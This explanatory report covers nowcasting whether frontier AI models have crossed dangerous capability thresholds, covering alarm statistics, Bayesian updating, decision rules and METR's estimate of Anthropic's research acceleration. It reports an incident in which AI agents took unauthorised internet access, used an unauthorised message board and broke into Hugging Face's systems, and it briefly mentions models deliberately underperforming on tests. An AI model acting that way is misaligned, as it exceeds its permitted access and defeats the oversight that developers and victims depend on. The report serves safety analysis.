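Across all 21 methods, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 6.5% to 68.4%. CUSUM would have raised fewer false alarms with a higher limit, so these results show how much the choice of settings matters, not that CUSUM is a bad method. Analysts studying AI have hardly any known crossings to help them choose those settings.

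Watching more signs raises the chance of a false alarm. If an analyst follows ten unrelated signs, each with a 5% weekly chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in any week is 40%. England's health agency deals with this by having staff assess its statistical alarms, and they act on only a small proportion.

The 5% figure may also be too optimistic. Statisticians usually set it to cover random variation, but cheaper models, new laws and press coverage can cause real increases without any crossing. If these causes raised false alarms to 20% of weeks, only 4% of alarms would be right. The autumn increase in attacks was real, so a better statistical test could not have shown whether a new ability caused it.

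### How Google Flu Trends failed

An indirect sign can also stop working after years of apparent success. Google Flu Trends tried to use Google searches to estimate the CDC's figure for the share of US doctor visits that involved flu-like illness. The CDC usually published that figure about two weeks late.

Google's engineers looked among 50 million search terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points on flu, so some terms were bound to match by chance. The engineers removed seasonal terms unrelated to illness, such as those about high school basketball, which is also popular in winter. But their model still depended partly on the season, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

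Google updated the model in 2009, but from August 2011 the model overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. In the 2011–12 season, its estimates were more than 50% too high, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Press coverage of flu may have prompted healthy people to search for symptoms, but it can't easily explain two years of errors. Changes to the search engine probably contributed. In 2011, Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either change could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

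A simpler method had a smaller average error, in percentage points of doctor visits, on data that researchers had not used to fit the models.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data, with an adjustment for the season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Combining the search data with the CDC data cut the error by a quarter, but the search data failed as a replacement for direct measurement.

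Signs of an AI crossing can fail in the same ways. Almost every measure of AI activity has risen since 2023, so an analyst who searched enough series would find some that seemed to predict the few crossings developers have announced. Companies also change their products constantly. If a developer tightens a biology filter, the number of blocked requests will rise even if neither the users nor the model has changed. Analysts should therefore choose their signs before looking at the data, record changes to filters and reporting rules, and regularly check the signs against direct evaluations.

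### The Hugging Face break-in

Counting rules are least useful for an unprecedented event, because it adds only one to the count. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the models' hacking ability. That break-in was better evidence of capability than hundreds of ordinary attacks.

The models found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems, without seeing the source code, and kept the attack going for days. OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings", which people often doubt. The attack closely matches OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which covers automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, so at least one existing system had very likely crossed it by July 12.

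The result is a lower bound under unusual conditions. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents also shared discoveries through an unauthorised message board and used a lot of computing power, so a single agent with a normal amount might have failed. The attack doesn't show that an ordinary customer could have done the same with a public model.

A rare event can outweigh a low starting probability. Suppose an attack of this kind would occur in one week out of ten if a model had the ability, but only in one week out of a thousand if none did, perhaps because skilled people passed off their own work as a model's. One such attack would raise the probability that a model has the ability from 1% to about 50%, compared with 14% for the alarm in the earlier example. Confirmation that no person directed the attack would raise it much further.

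Outsiders learned the facts in stages. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the companies' earlier statements.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent gains unauthorised internet access during training | Nothing |
| July 10–12 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An AI agent was responsible, but nobody knew which model |
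| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model took part |
| July 28 | OpenAI updates its statement | The stronger model was a research prototype, not meant for release |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full findings | Warning signs had appeared in May |

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without restrictions. Either would have been evidence about the public frontier. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the breach, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. This showed that the attack was mainly evidence about the internal frontier. An analyst who had updated an estimate of public models on July 16 would have needed to revise it on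 July 21.

The detection delay was short by the standards of this field. The public heard about the attack within a week and knew who was responsible within two, but three months passed between the first unauthorised internet access and its disclosure. One OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand the significance of these signs. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, a day after a security alert about other activity.

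The public also learned of the attack quickly because it reached another company, which noticed it and chose to disclose it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned of it much later.

### Abilities that nobody has used

Incidents can reveal an ability only after a person or an AI agent uses it and somebody notices. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company described the model's hacking skills. During that time, counting cyberattacks could not have revealed those skills unless someone had used the model in an attack.

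The absence of incidents is weak evidence that no threshold has been crossed when few people have both access to a model and a reason to misuse it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that some model crossed a biological threshold a year ago. If that ability would lead to a visible attempt about once every ten years, there is roughly a 10% chance of seeing one within the first year. A year without a visible attempt would lower the analyst's estimate only to about 48%. The estimate would hardly change if nobody outside a careful company could use the model.

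Cyberattacks are common and most do limited damage, so defenders can learn from early cases. A biological attack might kill a great many people the first time it succeeds, so an alarm that waits for an unusual number of cases could come too late. Failed attempts and suspicious orders might provide earlier signs, but a capable model could also help an attacker avoid the mistakes that produce them. For this kind of threshold, analysts have to rely on direct tests of the models.

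## From estimates to a probability, and from a probability to a decision

An analyst has to combine test results, an estimated release lag and some outside signs into one probability that a threshold has been crossed. A developer or government then has to decide whether that probability justifies safeguards.

### Allowing for an uncertain threshold

In the invented example, the chance that some existing model is above the threshold was 92% after allowing for release lags, assuming the threshold was exactly 160. Suppose instead that the analyst's best guess is 160, with a standard deviation of 3.

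The probability of a crossing depends on the gap between the frontier and the threshold. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so their variances add. With a four-month lag, the frontier estimate is 163.7, with a variance of 4. Adding the threshold's variance of 9 gives the gap a variance of 13, or a standard deviation of 3.6. The frontier is therefore about one standard deviation above the threshold, and the probability of a crossing falls from 97% to 85%.

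| Release lag | Threshold known to be 160 | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| None (public models only) | 22% | 35% |
| Two months | 73% | 63% |
| Four months | 97% | 85% |
| Six months | Over 99% | 95% |
| Weighted average of the three lags | 92% | 82% |

An uncertain threshold raises low chances, as in the earlier example with a threshold of 103, but it also lowers high ones.

### Updating on an outside sign

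Bayes' rule adds a new piece of evidence to an existing probability. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(sign | crossing) / P(sign | no crossing).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the sign is a series of attacks in which people with little skill exploit unknown software flaws. The analyst thinks the chance of seeing this by now would be 40% if a crossing had happened and 20% if it had not, so the ratio is 2. A probability of 82% is odds of about 4.5 to 1. Seeing the sign doubles the odds to about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

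The absence of the sign is also evidence. There would be a 60% chance of not seeing the sign if the threshold had been crossed and an 80% chance if it had not, a ratio of 0.75, so its absence would lower the probability of a crossing from 82% to 77%. An analyst who updates only when something alarming happens will end up with a probability that is too high.

One result of a test is often stronger evidence than the other. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. Suppose an easy test measures a skill that any model above the threshold needs, and that models above the threshold pass 95% of the time and models below it pass 50% of the time. The probability would rise from 82% to 90% if the best internal model passed, and fall to 31% if it failed.

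That fall depends on good elicitation. If weak prompting meant that models above the threshold failed 25% of the time and other models 60%, a failure would lower the probability only to 65%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio must account for all the evidence the analyst has already used. Failing to do this is the most serious mistake in combining evidence, and it is easy to make.

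Suppose three research groups publish new estimates of AI capability, one using a capability index, another a trend in time horizons and the third a forecasting model. Each result is twice as likely if a crossing has happened as if it has not. Multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives 8, which would raise the probability of a crossing from 82% to 97%.

But all three groups may have relied on METR's tasks, as most of the findings in Costa's audit did, and would then share any flaw in those tasks. If the groups have only restated one result, the combined ratio is 2 and the probability is 90%.

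Most cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the second group has an 80% chance of simply repeating the first group's conclusion because it uses the same data, and otherwise its result is as informative as the sign above. Its likelihood ratio, given the first result, is

(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 1.05.

The second estimate then raises the probability by less than half a percentage point.

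A similar calculation applies to the average of several estimates. If *n* estimates are equally precise and each pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, four estimates are worth 1.18 independent ones and ten are worth 1.22. However many more the analyst collects, the total never reaches 1.25.

Some of this overlap is deliberate. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, so that developers can learn about risky areas without testing each one exhaustively. Such a benchmark is a useful substitute for other tests, but adding it to them provides little new information.

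Double counting can also happen between steps of a nowcast. Suppose an analyst assumed longer release lags after reading that employees had described far more powerful unreleased models. The 82% then already reflects that report, so using it again as an outside sign would count it twice. To guard against this, an analyst can list the original data behind each estimate, give each group of related estimates a single likelihood ratio, and recalculate the answer with each group left out in turn.

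### Combining expert judgement with the model

Experts can help where data are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum suggests structured surveys of domain experts and forecasters to assess how a demonstrated capability changes the probability of harm. It also says experts can identify models that look similar on general benchmarks but differ in a narrow, dangerous skill.

Asking experts about individual inputs, such as the threshold or the release lag, is better than asking only for a final probability. They should answer before seeing the statistical model's result, or their answers may partly repeat it. In this example, three experts each disagree with the model about one input.

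| Source | Main assumption | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | Lags of two to six months, threshold near 160 | 82% |
| Expert A | Six-month lag | 95% |
| Expert B | Two-month lag | 63% |
| Expert C | Threshold near 166 | 28% |

There are two common ways to pool these answers. A simple average of the probabilities is 67%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives 73%, because this method gives more influence to confident answers such as Expert A's. The extra influence is reasonable if the confident expert knows something the others don't, but risky if the expert is overconfident. Either method can use unequal weights, ideally based on past accuracy, but few people have a record of judging whether thresholds have been crossed.

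The table is more useful than either average. Experts A and B could settle their disagreement by learning when the leading company's best model first worked. Expert C may accept the statistical model's estimates for every AI system and disagree only about how much ability the threshold requires. A clearer definition of the threshold might resolve that dispute, but more capability tests wouldn't.

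Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a rule that could preserve this kind of disagreement. Outside reviewers of the company's risk reports must say whether they disagree with the key claims and give their reasons, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings. But the policy requires a full review only when a report covers models above the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests one.

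### When to act

*Predictability and economic value* introduces the value of a forecast with a simple model that weather forecasters have long used to turn probabilities into decisions. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if a threshold had already been crossed.

| | No crossing | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Install safeguards | *C* | *C* |
| Do nothing | 0 | *L* |

If the probability of a crossing is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Installing safeguards is cheaper when *C* < *pL*, or

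*p* > *C* / *L*.

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the trigger is 5%. Both the combined estimate of 90% and the 22% estimate from public data alone are far above that, so a company deciding whether to add filters to a public model wouldn't need to estimate any release lags.

The rule also shows when more testing could change the decision. Failing the easy test would lower the probability from 82% to 31%, still well above 5%. To bring 82% down to 5%, a result would have to be about 86 times as likely without a crossing as with one. Waiting for a test that can't provide such strong evidence would leave the model unprotected for longer without changing the decision.

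Double counting matters most when the probability is near the trigger. If the probability starts at 1%, one sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to 2%, which is below the trigger. Treating three reports of that sign as independent would raise it to 7.5%, above the trigger, and lead a company to act by mistake.

*L* is the average loss after a crossing, not the damage from the worst possible attack. If an attack would cost $100 billion and a crossing would create a 1% chance of one before safeguards were otherwise ready, *L* is $1 billion. Safeguards costing $50 million over the same period would then have a trigger of 5%.

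### Disputed losses and imperfect safeguards

Nobody knows *L* with much confidence, because the number of potential attackers, their intentions and their chance of success are all uncertain. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there is no agreed way to turn test results into estimates of real-world risk. Critics can fairly say that an analyst could justify almost any trigger by choosing a suitable *L*.

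But people don't have to agree on *L* to agree on a decision. At a probability of 22%, safeguards are worthwhile if *L* is more than about 4.5 times *C*, so someone who puts *L* at ten times *C* and someone who puts it at a thousand times *C* would both adopt them. Publishing this break-even figure lets readers apply their own estimates of *L*.

Safeguards also fail sometimes, because users find ways round filters and thieves can steal models. If safeguards prevent only a share *e* of the loss, the rule becomes

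*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

If safeguards work half the time, the probability needed to justify them rises from 5% to 10%. At the estimated probability of 22%, they would still be justified if they prevented at least 23% of the loss.

The same formula applies when one company acts alone. If its models account for a third of the expected loss, even perfect safeguards on them have a trigger of 15%. Google DeepMind similarly warns in its safety framework that some safeguards have much less social value unless other developers adopt them too. This is a good argument for common rules but a weaker one for doing nothing, because the 15% trigger is still below 22%.

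The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but a catastrophic threshold may be crossed only once. Stephenson's 2025 study of early warnings for extreme hazards derived the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value. Suppose *p* is 4% and *L* is 20 times *C*. Doing nothing costs 0.8*C* on average, slightly less than the *C* that safeguards cost, but carries a 4% chance of losing 20*C*. A cautious government might reasonably pay *C* to avoid that chance, so the probability that triggers safeguards against a rare disaster should usually be below *C*/*L*.

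With a 5% trigger, almost any estimate would justify light safeguards, so a company needs a nowcast only for responses that are much more burdensome. In this invented comparison, each row assumes that the lighter responses are already in place.

| Response | Loss prevented, as a multiple of cost | Trigger | Worthwhile at 22%? | Worthwhile at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous requests | 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
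| Delay a release by a month | 3 | 33% | No | Yes |
| Stop training the next model | 1.05 | 95% | No | No |

### When alarms become routine

A low trigger produces many alarms that turn out to be wrong, and people may stop listening. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf* (2004), included this effect in the weather model. If only a share *q* of people heed a warning, the average cost when a forecaster issues one is

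*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*.

If *q* doesn't depend on the trigger, the best trigger is still *C*/*L*, because people who ignore every warning don't affect the choice. The best trigger changes if frequent warnings make people less willing to respond.

Suppose *L* is 20 times *C* and every probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, an assumption Roulston and Smith make to simplify the mathematics. The shares of people who respond are invented.

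| Trigger | Share who respond | Average cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5.5*C* |
| 20% | 50% | 5.6*C* |
| 20% | 80% | 3.0*C* |

Raising the trigger increases the expected loss slightly if the response stays at 50%, but cuts it by almost half if the response rises to 80%. The objection therefore holds for public warnings, which people can ignore.

It applies less to safeguards that a company builds into its own models, since users can't choose to ignore them. A false alarm about AI capability also differs from one about a storm, which may never come. Because the frontier keeps rising, an alarm about capability is often early instead of wrong. At the example's pace of 1.25 points a month, an alarm raised five points too soon would be correct four months later. Developers can also reserve urgent public warnings for high probabilities and use quieter responses, such as extra testing,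 for low ones.

### Setting a level for early warning

Safeguards take time to build, and capability can rise between tests, so a developer who waits until a model reaches the threshold will act too late. The usual solution is to leave a safety margin by acting at an alert level somewhat below the threshold.

OpenAI builds in a margin by treating a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out a crossing. Google DeepMind builds in another with "alert thresholds", which are designed to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If the model still appears far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but raising it repeatedly would use up the margin, so outsiders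 need to know about each change.

These alert thresholds differ from Google DeepMind's newer Tracked Capability Levels, which mark lesser but still significant risks. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

An analyst can estimate how large a margin should be with

margin = *g*(*τ* + *d*) + *zs*,

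where *g* is monthly growth, *τ* is the number of months between tests, *d* is the time needed to install safeguards and *s* is the standard deviation of the gap at the end of that period. The number *z* sets the acceptable risk, and is 1.645 for a 5% chance of passing the threshold unprotected.

In the continuing example, growth is 1.25 points a month, a thorough test has a standard deviation of 2, and installing safeguards takes a month.

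| Months between tests | Alert level, threshold known to be 160 | Alert level, threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 151.3 | 148.8 |
| Six | 147.3 | 144.9 |

With six months between tests and an uncertain threshold, the margin is about 15 points, or a year of progress. A developer may reasonably object to paying for safeguards that early. Testing more often, defining the threshold more clearly and preparing safeguards in advance would all allow a smaller margin.

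If capability can jump suddenly, the margin between the alert level and the threshold needs to be larger. For example, if capability had a one-in-four chance each month of jumping by five points, a model at the alert level of 151.3 would have more than a one-in-five chance of passing 160 within four months, compared with 5% without such jumps.

Quick tests during training can help catch such jumps. The Frontier Model Forum calls them "leading indicators" and advises closer testing when results depart sharply from past patterns. Unexpectedly low scores may also need investigation, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately. Some developers install safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible results, then continue detailed testing during a limited release. This reduces *d*, because the safeguards are in place before the tests finish.

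### How often companies test

Company frameworks set different intervals. The table's rows for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from their 2026 frameworks, and the rows for Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver come from METR's December 2025 comparison of policies.

| Company | What prompts a new assessment or report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
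| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a new frontier model, with more frequent early-warning tests if fast progress shrinks the safety buffer |
| OpenAI | Tests before deployment, and a decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models |
| Microsoft | A check of leading indicators at least every six months |
| Naver | A quarterly evaluation, or an earlier one if performance increases sixfold |

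Some of these dates are for reports rather than tests, and a new report can contain old results. Anthropic limits this problem by requiring each risk report to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

Testing less often can be better if it makes each test more accurate. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation, after finishing one round three days late. In the example with a known threshold, the longer interval increases the required margin from 8.7 points to 12.7. If rushing raised the test's standard deviation from 2 to 3, quarterly tests would need a margin of 10.2 points, still less than 12.7. But if rushed tests also underestimated capability by more than 2.5 points, careful tests every six months would be better.

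Anthropic also admitted then that it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. Its previous policy had mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, so the company relied on observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal at the time but that it might later need quantitative predictions.

### The EU code's forecasting duties

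The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to make such predictions. For each risk with defined tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. The company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also use its best efforts to gather relevant information from models already on the market.

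The code also requires a safety margin when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for three sources of error:

- changes in the risk itself, such as a model improving after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or the past inaccuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that users circumvent or disable

The code gives no formula or minimum size for the margin, but companies must describe the margin they used in a report to the EU's AI Office. They must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, so a company that waited for proof of a crossing would not comply. Companies can estimate the risk numerically, with ranges for both probability and damage in euros, which would supply much of the information needed for the *C*/*L* rule. But the code also accepts labels such as "moderate", which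 would not provide these numbers.

These duties produce forecasts of each company's own models, not a nowcast of the whole frontier. A forecast turns into a rough nowcast when its date arrives. If a company said in June that it had a 40% chance of passing a tier by December, an analyst in December can start from 40% and adjust for newer evidence. But the estimate may be old, because the code requires a review of the framework only once a year unless something important changes.

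The AI Office receives companies' frameworks without redactions and could combine their estimates. Suppose five companies each report a 20% chance of having passed comparable tiers. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one has passed is 67%. If all five copied the same joint forecast, and either all or none have passed, the chance is only 20%. The office would therefore need to know how the companies made their forecasts.

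Outsiders have less information. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its public summary for the code, gives no estimated dates for reaching higher tiers. METR (2025) published a template framework that companies can follow, with a section for these estimates.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use what it receives. In a July 2025 statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to track the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with strong technical experience in frontier AI.

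## Has AI already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the clearest real case for a nowcast, because the company has given several estimates of how close it is and METR has checked them against internal data. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had done. Whether AI had already doubled the pace of progress is a separate question, and based on the evidence, the chance that it had is a little below even.

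### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think that Claude Mythos 5.2 is close to this. The other is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings the progress that would take two years at the baseline rate. This second route has three conditions:

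- The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest extended progress it saw before AI gave such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- A continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

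Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can meet the threshold before the doubling happens.

Other capability thresholds concern a level of ability, but this one concerns a rate of change. If *g*₀ is the baseline rate and *g(t)* is the current one, the pace has doubled when

*g(t)* / *g*₀ ≥ 2.

A rate of progress is harder to estimate than a level of capability. In a hypothetical example, an index normally rises by 12 points a year, and each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. Two models released a year apart give an estimate of yearly growth with a standard error of 2.8 points, or 0.24 as a ratio to normal growth. If the models are released only three months apart, the standard error of the ratio is 0.94, almost as large as the increase from 1 to 2 that a doubling would produce.

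Waiting for a full year of data delays the estimate. If the pace had suddenly doubled at the start of October 2025, growth over the 12 months to July 2026 would have averaged only 1.75 times the baseline. In its original filing of October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

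### How the estimates changed in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields.

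Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of July 15. The company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one of the models Anthropic was using internally, "Model 2", appeared to be stronger than Mythos, and that the company did not plan to release it.

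METR also read a private version of the August report, whose central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because readers of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97.

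| Date in 2026 | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's risk report | Very low risk from automated research |
| May | METR's review | Evidence inadequate, but conclusion acceptable |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, on models of July 15 | Faster, but by less than a factor of two |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| By early November | Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7 times as fast |
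| November 2 | Anthropic's amended filing | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | Around twice as fast, with high uncertainty |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that the July models had crossed |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

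The figures for the Opus 5.5 and Haiku cards come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future progress. In nowcasting notation, the November 10 determination is about P(*T* ≤ *t* + *h*), the chance of a crossing within some future period *h*. Anthropic did not disclose the length of that period, which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Because the determination is a forecast, it does not show that the pace of progress had doubled by November 10.

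Anthropic's position changed as the evidence and the company's expectations changed, but the wording of the threshold stayed the same. Anthropic says the July version of the policy was still current on December 2.

The determination matters because the policy describes what Anthropic plans to do at this point. It plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for security threats from insiders (including its own AI systems), conduct systematic alignment assessments, and pursue ambitious security research. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told investors in the November 2 filing that it had no plans to let Claude design and build successors without substantial human oversight.

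### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test those models.

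The main public estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 / growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from the Haiku card's figure of about 1.7. Scores for public models alone could show just a single jump when Mythos arrived, not a lasting change in pace. Later models help to distinguish the two. Suppose, for illustration, that an index normally rises by one point a month, and a model released six months after October 2025 scores 12 points above the October level instead of six. The pace may have doubled, or there may have been a one-off gain of six points. Four months later, the next model would be at 16 points after a one-off gain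 and at 20 if the pace had doubled. If that model is unreleased, only people with access to internal scores can tell the difference.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which put public and unreleased models on the same timeline and removed the effect of varying delays before public release. According to Brinsa, the scores of the latest unreleased models fitted a sustained acceleration better than a single jump.

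The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the statistical assumptions, which matter at least as much.

| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions, including how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | Around 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

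Brinsa adds that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to a substantially lower or higher figure.

METR offered two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would make its later progress look too fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case 1.4 could be too low. The threshold is about Anthropic's own progress, so its models are the natural comparison, but the gap between the two results is a reason to trust 1.9 less.

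METR's overall judgment also drew on the redacted evidence, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic withheld this evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The overall judgment is close to the public figure of 1.9, which suggests that the private evidence didn't strongly support a different central estimate. It may still have made METR more confident that the acceleration was real.

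Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgment. That judgment is more credible because METR took no payment for the work and controlled its own conclusions, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. But the team was not unanimous, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

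### The chance that the pace has doubled

METR did not attach a probability to its range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose an analyst treats it as a 90% interval and assumes that the logarithm of the acceleration follows a normal curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then

*s* = (ln 3 − ln 1.3) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.254.

If the central estimate is *m*, the chance that the true acceleration is above two is

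P(acceleration > 2) = 1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln *m*) / *s*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value. With a centre of 1.9, the chance is 42%. With a centre of 2, it is 50%. Treating the range as an 80% interval instead barely changes the result, raising 42% to 44%.

The choice of baseline has a larger effect. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress before AI gave significant help, but METR's figure of 1.9 uses the average rate over 19 months. METR warned that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company had a sustained stretch 10% faster than the average, measuring against it would reduce the figure from 1.9 to 1.73.

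| Assumption | Central estimate | Chance of exceeding two |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | 2.0 | 50% |
| Main AECI result | 1.9 | 42% |
| Fastest earlier stretch 10% above the average | 1.73 | 28% |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 8% |

An earlier baseline would instead make the recent acceleration look larger. The best score on Epoch AI's public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's baseline falls almost entirely after that change, so adding data from 2023 would lower the baseline rate. But Anthropic's threshold is based on the fastest earlier rate, so the slower progress of 2023 would be the wrong comparison.

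It is also uncertain how well the index measures progress. METR's estimate concerns well-specified, easily graded tasks, and it is unclear how performance on these relates to wider ability. Models that improve quickly at such tasks may improve more slowly at choosing which experiment to run. Naam's earlier comparison with OpenAI's internal data found that models did much worse on the company's own work than general benchmarks would suggest. However, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which could hide some of its newest models' progress.

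These estimates are for October 2026. A crossing by July 15 is less likely, because there were three fewer months of data and of possible acceleration. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed by then. A 30% or 40% chance would fit both this and METR's public conclusion that a crossing was "plausible". Even with a crossing possible, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

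### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very uncertain.

Anthropic gave a similar account in its August report. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. New research ideas usually become harder to find, so the initial speed-up could have faded if AI had not helped sustain it.

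People at Anthropic disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could be right if new employees were also running more experiments with AI. The public can't judge METR's figure of 80% because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence behind it.

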